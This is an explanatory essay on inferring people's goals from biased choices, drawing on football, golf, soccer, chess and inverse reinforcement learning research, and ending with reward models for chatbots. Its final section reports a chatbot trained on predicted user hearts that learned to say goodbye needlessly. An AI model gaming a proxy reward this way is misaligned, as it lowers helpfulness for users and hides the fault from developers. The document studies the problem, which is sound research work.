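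Coaches can also react to a bad season. Sam Pittman of Arkansas relied heavily on a binder of statistical recommendations in 2022, when his team converted 45% of its fourth downs. According to CBS Sports' *No punt intended*, he then put the binder away, and Arkansas has converted more than 60% every year since. A coach who attempts only the easier conversions will succeed more often, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that his judgement is better than the binder's recommendations.

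### Why coaches now go for it more often

NFL teams went for it on fourth down about as often in 2014 as in 1994, but far more often after that. The figures up to 2024 come from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), and those for 2025 from Newsday.

| Season | Attempts | Share converted |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 46% |
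| 2024 | 766 | 57% |
| 2025, with one week left | 837 | 55% |

With a week left in the 2025 season, each team had played 16 games, as many as in the full 2014 season, so the last row can be compared directly with the 451 for 2014. In *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions*, Ruscio and Guiliano (2021) found no upward trend from 2001 to 2017 in how often teams went for it on fourth down, but the rate in each of the next two seasons was higher than in any of those years.

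Some coaches were still becoming more aggressive on fourth down in 2026. Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions went for it on his own 24-yard line late in a game against Green Bay, and *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more* (Smith, 2026) reported that Johnson, who coaches the Chicago Bears, was going for it more often than Campbell. Two weeks later, *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* (Smith, 2026) ranked the coaches of Detroit and New England as the top two. A ranking that changes this quickly is weak evidence of lasting differences in the coaches' attitudes.

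Teams can go for it more often on fourth down without their coaches becoming bolder. New kickoff rules have moved the average starting position forward by more than five yards in two years, Newsday reports, so drives more often reach the part of the field where coaches have always been willing to go for it. But coaches have also changed what they do in similar situations. On fourth-and-1, they went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024, according to Fox Sports. With five yards or fewer to gain, the rate rose from 21% in 2017 to about 35%, according to The 33rd Team's *2023 NFL Week 1* (2023). The NFL's *When are teams being more aggressive on fourth down?* (2019) held distance, score, field position and time constant, and estimated that teams with two yards to gain at the opponent's 40 went for it 25.1% more often in 2019 than in earlier seasons.

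Better plays, such as the Eagles' tush push, explain part of the rise. The success rate on fourth-and-1 went up only from 65% to 71%, but this probably understates the improvement, because coaches were also attempting conversions they would once have avoided, and those should have been harder. For every 100 plays listed as fourth-and-1, teams attempted 42 conversions and made about 27 in 2014, and attempted 71 and made about 50 in 2024. If the original 42 attempts still succeeded 65% of the time, the 29 additional ones would have had to succeed about 80% of the time. Offences more likely improved on both groups of attempts.

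Even so, new plays can't explain why coaches used to kick. By Romer's estimate, going for it on fourth-and-1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines was better than kicking if the chance of success was above 39%. The success rate in 2014 was already 65%.

Coaches may have corrected their beliefs about the odds. As some evidence of this, 104 of the 136 teams in college football's top division now use the binder that Pittman put away. Its creator, Michael McRoberts, first offered it to teams in 2013, and CBS Sports reports that its advice has barely changed since. Yet college teams went for it on 25.4% of fourth downs in 2024, up from 20.0% in 2016. Better advice cannot account for the increase, but greater trust in the advice could. McRoberts thinks coaches became more willing after seeing their peers defy convention. Ruscio and Guiliano similarly suggest that the Philadelphia Eagles'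 success made it safer for other coaches to follow the analysts' advice. The Eagles won the Super Bowl in the 2017 season after going for it more than any other team. The timing fits, but a coach who watched them win might have learned that attempts succeed more often than he thought, or that fans forgive coaches for trying.

Coaches' choices near the goal line are more revealing. McRoberts says coaches still resist going for it from three or four yards out, even though the binder recommends it, because the chance of a touchdown may be below 50%. These coaches have the recommendation and know the odds are about even, so underestimating their chances does not explain the kicks. They may distrust the binder, fear blame, or hate to end a long drive with nothing. They may also forget how poor the opponent's field position will be after a failed attempt, which could also explain the kicks in Romer's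 example at the 2-yard line.

The criticism coaches face has also changed. Failed fourth-down attempts still bring second-guessing, as Maaddi (2024) shows in *The reward isn't always greater than the risk for aggressive coaches*, but kicking now attracts criticism as well. After the 2024 season, NBC Sports called Mike Tomlin's fourth-down decisions "obscenely suboptimal", citing a late punt that cut his team's chance of winning from 66% to 52% in a game it won. A coach who fears criticism now has a reason to go for it, even if his beliefs and his taste for risk haven't changed.

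Some of the league's 2014 coaches have also been replaced. If owners replaced cautious coaches with bolder ones, the league's average would rise without any coach changing his mind. To rule this out, an analyst would have to follow coaches who kept their jobs throughout. Turnover could also explain the league-wide rise in estimated risk tolerance that Sandholtz and colleagues found.

Success rates have risen along with attempts. This adds to Brill and colleagues' evidence that coaches' main reason for kicking was not that they could see their chances were poor. A mixture of wrong beliefs and fear of blame fits better, but the trend can't show how much each contributed.

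### A longer extra point

After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point or run a play from the 2-yard line for two. In 2015 the NFL lengthened the kick from about 20 yards to 33 and left the two-point play where it was. League statistics show that kickers made 99.3% of extra points in 2014 and 94.2% in 2015. The success rate a two-point play needed to match the kick's average points therefore fell from 49.7% to 47.1%. Teams converted about 48% of their two-point attempts, so a coach who wanted as many points as possible would, on average, have done better to kick before the change and go for two after it.

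Two-point attempts rose from 59 to 94, or from about 5% of touchdowns to about 7%. Coaches responded in the expected direction, but a Boltzmann-rational coach who cared only about points would have responded far more. In 2014, going for two was worth 0.96 points on average and kicking was worth 0.993, so such a coach would need a β of about 90 to go for two only 5% of the time. In 2015, going for two was worth 0.018 points more than kicking, and with the same β he would go for two more than 80% of the time.

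So random mistakes by coaches who value only points can't explain the choices. Coaches may have kept kicking from habit, from a dislike of risk or because nobody blames a coach for taking the usual point. The 48% may also be too high, since a team has only a few plays designed for this situation, and they would soon stop surprising opponents if the coach used them after every touchdown. Late in a game, the score often determines the choice as well.

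A later rule change lets teams prepare the balls used for kicks in advance, which has lengthened field-goal range. Newsday counted a record 105 attempts from at least 55 yards in 2025. A coach who wants only to win and one who dislikes risk would both kick more long field goals under this rule, so the increase in long attempts doesn't help distinguish them.

The new kickoff rules could provide a better test. They give the opponent about five more yards after every score, which is worth 5/18 ≈ 0.28 points on Romer's scale. A made field goal always leads to a kickoff, but a team that goes for a touchdown and fails doesn't kick off. If the attempt succeeds 45% of the time, the change therefore makes going for it more attractive relative to a certain field goal by 0.55 × 0.28 ≈ 0.15 points. Other things being equal, coaches who consider the opponent's field position should now go for it more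 often near the goal line, while coaches who compare only the immediate points have no reason to change.

### Putts for par and birdie

In a professional golf tournament, the player with the fewest total strokes usually wins, so every stroke counts the same. Each hole has a *par*, the number of strokes a good player should need. Finishing one under par is a birdie, and finishing one over is a bogey. A putt for birdie and an equally difficult putt for par have the same effect on the total, so a player who cares only about the total should make them equally often.

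*Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (Pope and Schweitzer, 2011) tested for loss aversion using more than 2.5 million laser-measured putts from the PGA Tour. Golfers made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than comparable par putts, and tended to leave them short. At that rate, a player would lose about one stroke over 50 birdie putts, close to the paper's estimate of the loss per tournament.

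Pope and Schweitzer found that the gap in success rate between par and birdie putts remained after they allowed for earlier putts on the same green. Those putts could have explained the gap, because a par putt often follows a missed birdie putt, which shows the player how the ball rolls there. They concluded that golfers are loss-averse, with par as the reference point, and so take more care to avoid a bogey than to gain a birdie.

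Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, compared scores on two US Open holes, at Pebble Beach and Oakmont, that organisers had changed from par 5 to par 4. Players took fewer strokes when the same hole was a par 4, though par has no effect on who wins. This avoids the problem of comparing different putts, but the tournaments took place in different years, so the weather, equipment and field of players also changed.

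Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that golfers care only about their total score and play every stroke to minimize it. They don't show whether the extra care over par putts is a preference or a mistake, because golfers would putt the same way in either case. A golfer who would gladly accept more bogeys for a lower total is making a mistake, and a coach should help him correct it. One who hates bogeys may be content to take an extra stroke per tournament to avoid some of them.

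### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in soccer gives one player a shot from 12 yards with only the goalkeeper to beat. The ball travels so fast that the keeper usually has to pick a side before he sees where it is going. If both players care only about whether the kick scores, each should be unpredictable, and the kicker should score equally often on either side. If he scored more often on one side, he would shoot there more until keepers adjusted.

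*Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) reports these scoring rates from 1,417 penalties. A kicker's stronger side is the side he kicks to more naturally.

| | Keeper dives to kicker's weaker side | Keeper dives to kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Let *g* be the probability that the keeper dives to the weaker side. The kicker does equally well with both kicks when

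$$58.3g+95.0(1-g)=92.9g+69.9(1-g)$$

which gives *g* ≈ 42%. Keepers actually chose that side 42.3% of the time. The corresponding calculation for kickers predicts that they will use their weaker side 38.5% of the time, and they did so 40.0% of the time.

This close match rules out any sizeable shared bias towards one side, whether from a mistaken belief or a motive unrelated to scoring. It would not reveal a motive that affected both sides equally, such as a fear of missing the goal. Palacios-Huerta also tested individual players with at least 30 penalties and found that most mixed their choices well. That evidence is weaker, because a player with 12 kicks to one side and 18 to the other could easily show a gap of 15 percentage points by chance.

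Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalty kicks from the French and Italian leagues in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*. Kickers aimed at the middle of the goal 17% of the time, though they scored on 81% of those kicks, compared with 74% of kicks to the sides. Keepers stayed in the middle only about 2% of the time. With only 79 kicks to the middle, the seven-point gap could be luck, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the players were choosing optimally. If the gap is real, kickers may avoid the middle because a shot straight at a motionless keeper looks foolish.

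Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, argue that keepers dive too often. Keepers stayed in the middle for only 6% of 286 penalties, though they stopped 33% of the shots when they did, compared with 14% when they dived left and 13% when they dived right. The researchers suggest that conceding a goal feels worse after standing still, because people expect a keeper to dive.

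The 33% save rate for staying comes from six saves in 18 attempts. If staying were no better than diving, luck would produce at least six saves about 3% of the time, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Keepers may have stayed when something in the kicker's run-up suggested a shot down the middle, in which case staying as a habit would work less well. And if keepers stayed more often, kickers would aim at the corners more. These objections reduce the estimated disadvantage of diving but don't rule out an action bias. To test whether blame plays a role, a club could tell its keepers in advance that it will not criticise them for standing still, and see whether they dive less.

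## Experiments in which the true values are known

A golfer who takes extra care over par putts may hate bogeys or may be making a mistake. We can't tell which from his putts because nobody knows his true reward function. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward function herself. She programs a planner with a chosen bias, records the simulated person's actions, and checks whether a method can correctly infer the reward function from that record. The fourth-down bot, whose objective was known, allowed one rough check of this kind, but a simulation lets her repeat the test with many biases and as much data as she likes.

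Most of these tests use a *gridworld*, a small map on which a simulated person walks from square to square towards places with different rewards. A gridworld is far simpler than a football game, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on coaches, and even one that succeeds there may not.

### When a bias looks like a preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who hold false beliefs or who are *time-inconsistent*, meaning they make plans and later abandon them. In a common model of time inconsistency, called hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward *d* steps away is divided by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures the person's impatience. The value rises steeply just before the person reaches the reward, so they may choose a small treat nearby over a larger one slightly farther away.

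Their walker chooses between doughnuts and a vegetarian cafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doughnuts are worth 5 to her, the cafe is worth 10, and *k* is 1. The cafe is six steps away, and the street to it passes the doughnut shop after four steps.

| Where she is | Doughnuts | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5/5 = 1.0 | 10/7 = 1.4 |
| At the shop door | 5/1 = 5.0 | 10/3 = 3.3 |

She sets out for the cafe and ends up eating doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call a person who doesn't foresee this *naive*. A *sophisticated* person does foresee it, and takes a detour around the shop if there is one. With a detour of eight steps, the cafe is worth 10/9, or about 1.1, at the start, which is still more than the doughnuts. If there is no detour, she knows she will give in, so she heads for the doughnuts from the beginning.

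Suppose an analyst watches the sophisticated walker on three days, and the detour is open on only one of them. The walker eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once. An analyst who allows only for random error will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, by (log 2)/β ≈ 0.69/β in the Boltzmann formula, but the cafe is worth twice as much to her. The detour is the best clue to this, since someone who preferred doughnuts would have no reason to take a longer route to avoid them, but the analyst has to treat it as a mistake.

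Evans and colleagues gave their model a similar record, in which two walks ended with doughnuts and one ended at the cafe. The model estimated the walker's preferences, impatience and random error together, and gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. When they removed time inconsistency from the model, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

This record had no preset answer, so the researchers compared the model with 50 people who saw the same walks. They report that 54% (27 people) also chose the cafe, but guessing could easily produce that result. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that people recognise this bias. When 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the cafe before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of her route.

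False beliefs can mislead an analyst in the same way. The walker may have taken the longer route because she wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop there was closed. One walk isn't enough to rule this out, so the model spreads its probability over several explanations.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias and found that assuming the wrong bias can be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Suppose one of two rewards is worth 4 and the other 1, and the analyst thinks either is equally likely to be the larger. The farther reward is in fact the larger, but the person plans only a few steps ahead, never considers it, and takes the nearer one. The analyst wrongly assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Such a person would take the nearer reward 95% of the time if it were the larger and 5% of the time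 if it were the smaller. The analyst's probability for the truth therefore falls from 50% to 5%, and a second such choice lowers it to 0.2%. If she had known about the short horizon, she would have stayed at 50%, because the person would have taken the nearer reward in either case.

### Learning the bias along with the reward

An analyst who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on maps of 14 by 14 squares. They simulated a perfect planner and five biased ones (naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), as well as a version of each of the six that chose with random error.

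A neural network served as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy, and training adjusts it until its policies match the demonstrators' behaviour. The researchers can then hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that best explain behaviour on other maps. To score the inferred rewards, they had a perfect planner act on them and measured how much of the available true reward it collected. The table averages their published results over each group of six demonstrators.

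| How the network models the planner | Demonstrators without random error | Demonstrators with random error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a perfect planner | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns, starting from a perfect planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learns from scratch | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and the analyst didn't have to know which was better. It helped most with demonstrators who were both time-inconsistent and prone to random error. For these, the Boltzmann assumption recovered 77% of the reward with naive demonstrators and 75% with sophisticated ones, while learning from tasks with known rewards recovered 99% with both. The Boltzmann assumption recovered 91% with demonstrators whose only bias was random error, so time inconsistency reduced its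 recovery by about 15 percentage points.

Shah and colleagues suggest that an analyst who finds the best square on the map can score nearly as well as possible, even if she gets the other squares wrong.

Learning from scratch failed because nothing in the data separates a person who seeks rewards from one who avoids them, the same reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Yet it predicted behaviour better than the other methods. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started from a perfect planner. An exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the reward from the same demonstrators but predicted only 26% of their moves. Prediction is hard because a square often has several equally good moves. The method that predicted best in this experiment had recovered almost none of the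 true reward, whereas in the hockey study Luo treated a better fit to play as a sign that the learned reward function was closer to the true one.

When the demonstrator was a perfect planner and the analyst assumed so, the network recovered 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their networks date from 2019, and better ones might remove most of the loss, but the analyst would still need to assume that the person is roughly competent or have some tasks where the reward is known.

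### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Chan and colleagues tested whether an analyst can learn more from a biased person's choices than from a perfect planner's. They gave the analyst the correct model of each simulated person and used 20 randomly generated problems with 64 possible reward functions each. For seven of the eight biases, some strength of the bias made 30 observed choices more informative than 30 choices by a perfect planner. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses, based on prospect theory.

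A driving simulation shows why. A car has to merge into traffic, and the driver has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whichever of the four she has. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing from her behaviour, and typically still assigns the true reward function a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she tries to overtake by driving off the road. The typical probability then rises to 50%.

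Like the far-sighted driver's merge, Harbaugh's decision to go for it against Kansas City in 2021 was uninformative about his motive, because he would have made the same choice under each motive considered. A worse decision maker might have chosen differently depending on the motive.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would help only if the analyst knew how short-sighted they were being. An analyst who saw the driver leave the road and assumed that she plans far ahead might conclude that she likes driving on grass.

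### How accurate the model of the person must be

No analyst will have an exact model of a coach's biases, so it matters how quickly the answers get worse as the model becomes less accurate. In many of the tests by Chan and colleagues, an analyst who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the analyst confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

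Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general rule relating errors in the model of a person to errors in the inferred reward. They proved two results, one discouraging and one encouraging. The discouraging result is that a person can behave almost exactly as the analyst assumes and still lead her to a badly wrong reward. In their example, the unknown reward is a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst sees a single action that would suit someone with a value near 1. The person's true value is near 0, but people with such low values overrate a tiny range of actions around the one she saw. The model is wrong only in that range, so its average error is tiny, but the analyst infers a value near 1, which is almost as wrong as possible.

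They consider such cases contrived, since the person's bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. Their encouraging result rules them out by assuming that the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward and has a single peak (more precisely, that it is strongly log-concave). The expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D_{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

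Here θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. The divergence *D* measures how far the assumed choice probabilities π̃ are from the real ones π*, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant *c* is larger when the probability of a choice depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the largest error the formula allows.

The condition can fail in ordinary problems. On a three-by-three map in the paper, moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the guarantee does not apply.

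Hong and colleagues also show that a small error in the discount factor produces only a small divergence. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that no guarantee holds under such an error, because Hong and colleagues assume a limited family of reward functions and data that identify one of them.

One experiment tested the idea on ten people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The analyst has to infer the pad's location from how people fly. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed expert flying could mistake the crash site for the pad.

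The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human. They then changed the analyst's model in steps, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitator. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model became more like the imitator.

This is encouraging, but the steps were designed to lead directly to the right answer. In practice, an improvement to a model may correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it. Suppose a coach underestimates both his chance of converting on fourth down and the cost of failing. The two errors push in opposite directions, so he may choose about as well as a coach with neither. If an analyst adds only the first error to her model of the coach, the model becomes more realistic, but her estimate of his reward function gets worse, because she will expect him to kick more than he does and wrongly conclude that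 he enjoys taking risks.

### Imperfect play against an opponent

In a competitive game, the value of a move also depends on how well the other side plays. Methods for such games have usually assumed that both sides play a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, point out that hardly anyone believes this of players in Go or team sports. Their method searches for the reward function that minimizes how far the observed players fall short of equilibrium play.

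One experiment uses a game in which two predators chase two prey on a five-by-five grid. At each step, the predators lose points equal to the distance between the more isolated prey and its nearest predator, and the prey gain the same number. If one prey is five squares from its nearest predator and the other is three, the predators lose five points and the prey gain five. The predators need to split up, because if both chase the same prey, the other can escape.

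The researchers calculated near-equilibrium strategies, then made each of the four players depart from them at random on 5%, 10% or 20% of moves. At 20%, all four followed their strategies at the same time only 41% of the time. Even then, the inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.66 with the true ones. Two earlier methods that assume optimal play, which Wang and Klabjan had adapted to the larger game, reached correlations of 0.12 and 0.11.

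The researchers gave the method a hint by making it favour reward functions in which predators do better when their average distance to the prey is small. This must account for some of the correlation, but the two rival methods received the same hint and still did badly. Early in training, when the new method relied mostly on the hint, its players also used visibly different tactics.

The greater limitation is that the mistakes were random. Over 32,000 recorded sequences, random mistakes roughly cancel out. If the predators had always chased the same prey because neither thought to split up, their mistakes would not have cancelled out, and the method might have found a reward function that made chasing one prey look sensible. Coaches' tendency to kick too often is closer to this kind of mistake.

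### People with an assigned goal

Experimenters can't program people's biases, but they can tell people what to aim for. In *Inverse Bayesian Optimization* (Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2021), 28 people searched for an invisible target on a computer screen. Each click had to be within 0.2 inches of the last, and clicks closer to the target scored higher. Everyone played at least 228 rounds.

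The second click is revealing because its angle shows how the player balances *exploitation* of what he knows against *exploration*. Suppose that his first click raised his score by 5 points. If he continues in the same direction, he can expect about 5 more. He doesn't know whether turning left or right would help, so if he turns, he gives up some of the expected gain but learns something new.

The researchers compared each player with three standard rules from computer search. One, the upper confidence bound, judges each spot by a high quantile of its possible scores, much as the fourth-down model judged each option by a single quantile. If a step sideways changes the score by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a player who uses the 84th percentile will turn 45 degrees, while one who uses the median will go straight.

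Players differed widely. For most, the best fit was either the upper confidence bound or a rule that maximises the chance of any improvement. But many explored more than any of the three rules could explain, so the researchers had to extend the rules to describe them.

These players may have liked exploring, but they may also have been planning well. A round lasted between three and ten clicks, so what a player learned from the second click could help with all the later ones. The standard rules select each click without planning later ones, so they may undervalue that information. Even when the experiment assigns the goal, an analyst who assumes the wrong planning method could mistake foresight for a liking for risk.

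### Chess: weak play or a different aim

In chess, the rules define the goal, and engines far stronger than any human can estimate how much worse each move is than the best one. The players are real people with the usual human biases. An analyst can therefore estimate the size of their mistakes without having created those mistakes herself.

One approach models mistakes by skill level. Maia, a family of neural networks trained on human games, predicts the likely moves of players at a given rating, including their typical errors. Such a model describes how a weak player's policy differs from a strong player's. It does not separate the policy into an aim and a planner, so it can't show why the weak player chose a bad move.

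*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) tries to explain the mistakes by estimating how much thinking a player does. It models the player as running an *anytime algorithm*, one that can stop at any moment and give its best answer so far, and infers from the player's choices how long the algorithm ran.

Suppose a player can win a pawn, but doing so lets his opponent take a knight, worth three pawns, two moves later. If he looks only one move ahead, capturing the pawn is worth +1 and he always does it. If he looks far enough ahead, capturing is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and he leaves the pawn alone. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that a player who usually captures wants something other than to win. If her model includes a limited budget for looking ahead, she can explain the capture as a mistake by a player who wants to win.

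The paper applies this approach to mazes, language and chess. It reports that the models can outperform older models of limited rationality, and that the inferred budgets meaningfully measure people's skill and the difficulty of a task. This is good evidence that a single level of randomness doesn't capture the structure of some errors.

The budget model also suggests a way to tell low skill from a different aim, by changing how hard a mistake is to see while keeping its consequences the same. If the opponent could take the knight on the next move, a player with a small budget would probably notice and leave the pawn alone, but a player who loves capturing pawns would still take the pawn. The same comparison could help explain why the coach kicks two yards from the end zone. A reminder of where a failed attempt would leave the opponent should change his mind if he kicks because he forgets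 this, but not if he kicks because he fears blame.

A player with a different aim can look unskilled if the analyst assumes he is pursuing the official goal. In a tournament, a win usually counts 1 and a draw ½. Suppose that one move gives a player a 40% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing, and another gives him 10% and 85%. The first is worth 0.55 points on average and the second 0.525, so the second looks like a small error. But if a draw would be enough to win him the tournament, the second move raises his chance of getting what he needs from 70% to 95%. A model that estimated his skill from such games by assuming he wanted to maximize his average points would rate him too low, and many of his "errors" would be in positions too simple for a player of his strength to misjudge.

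### Biases that nobody chose

When experimenters simulate a bias, they pick it from a list of known ones and usually apply it the same way throughout. They can also produce far more data than a coach can. The network that learned from tasks with known rewards needed 7,000 such tasks, while a coach may face only a few dozen comparable fourth downs in a season. Nobody can be certain of the coach's goal on any of those downs.

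Real people may also have different biases in different tasks. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks, because people often have rules of thumb for particular situations. For example, a coach might be overconfident about his offence and too cautious about his kicker.

Chan and colleagues explain that they did not test their methods on real people because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the person's true reward. They could have asked people what they valued, but those reports may also be biased. Assigning a goal only partly solves this problem, since a volunteer may also want to finish early, satisfy his curiosity or impress the experimenter.

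Most research in this area still starts from rational choice. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe both economists' and computer scientists' methods as assuming that people maximise an expected reward.

If a coach has a bias that no one has modeled, his record may not reveal it. The network that learned from scratch predicted its demonstrators' actions well but recovered almost none of what they wanted. The researchers knew this only because they had written the rewards themselves.

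## What carries over to AI systems that learn from human behaviour

Developers of AI systems face the analyst's problem too when they train systems on records of what people chose, because the systems then act on what they learned. A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that can produce many replies to the same request. Developers often train a second program, the *reward model*, to score replies as people would, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The reward model's scores take the place of points or wins in a game, so errors in them change how the chatbot behaves.

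### Where the feedback comes from

Developers have traditionally inferred what people value by paying raters to read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. These comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use records that people leave behind anyway.

Usage logs are the largest source. They record what users clicked, copied or marked with a thumbs-up, but often contain little evidence of what users thought. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on real conversations, found that about 82% of users' follow-up messages expressed no explicit opinion of the previous reply. It searches such messages for implicit approval. It also checks complaints about refused requests, because a refusal can be justified even if the user dislikes it. The resulting reward model performed as well as conventional ones or better.

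Users of writing and coding assistants also edit what the assistant produces. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes how a developer can use these edits, either by training the assistant to produce the edited text or by treating each edit as a comparison in which the user preferred the new version to the old one. Unlike a thumbs-down, an edit shows where the fault was, but a user in a hurry may fix one fault and leave others.

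In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and the system either copies the behaviour or infers a reward function from it. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The reward function had 360 million parameters and covered trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

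### Comparisons as Boltzmann choices

Most reward models for comparisons use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *u* is the score of a reply, the probability that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two actions, with scores in place of action values and β set to 1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that researchers use both names for it. If raters prefer *a* 69% of the time, its score must be 0.8 higher than the alternative's, by the same calculation as for the coach who went for it on 69% of fourth downs. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

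Comparisons have a great advantage over a coach's record because the developer can ask about any pair of outcomes, including ones that nobody would choose. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem that unlimited comparisons between whole sequences of events determine the total reward of every sequence, up to a constant, if raters see everything the system did and choose according to the formula. Potential-based shaping, which hides a coach's reward function from anyone who only watches his choices, usually changes all these totals by the same amount, so it leaves no doubt about which policy is best. The theorem still assumes a particular planner, and Lang and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that some such assumption is unavoidable.

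### Cues that accompany approval

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, two of which also had a reward for predicted hearts. In a live test, they assigned users to the versions at random.

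| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the largest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. The pleasant ending is a confounder because it leads to both the word and the heart.

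An invented example shows that this could produce the whole difference. Suppose that replies at pleasant endings get hearts 0.55% of the time and other replies 0.05% of the time, regardless of wording. If 10% of all replies come at pleasant endings, the average rate is 0.10%. If 30% of replies containing "bye" come at pleasant endings, the rate for those containing "bye" is 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.20%, twice the average, even though the word itself has no effect on hearts.

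The reward model had looked reliable before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts. Those versions had not been trained to win hearts, so goodbyes still mostly came at the end of conversations. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, so the chatbot could still say goodbye to a user who is leaving. In this study they kept the weight on hearts low.

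Confounding can also come from the users. Suppose that programmers mostly ask about code and like short replies, while beginners mostly ask about cooking and like long ones. A reward model trained on their ratings will learn to favour short replies about code, and a beginner who asks about code will get a reply too terse to follow. Causal approaches to preference learning estimate how a person's judgement would change if one feature of the reply changed and everything else stayed the same. Doing this from logs requires positivity and no unmeasured confounding, the same two conditions that the field-goal study needed. The logs in this example contain too few beginners with questions about code, but assigning requests to raters at random would supply more.

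Other remedies target particular cues. Reward models can favour long replies for being long. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) train the reward model on pairs of replies with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. This reduced the bias and led to more concise replies. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues (2026) use people's stated reasons for their preferences. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions differed from those in training.

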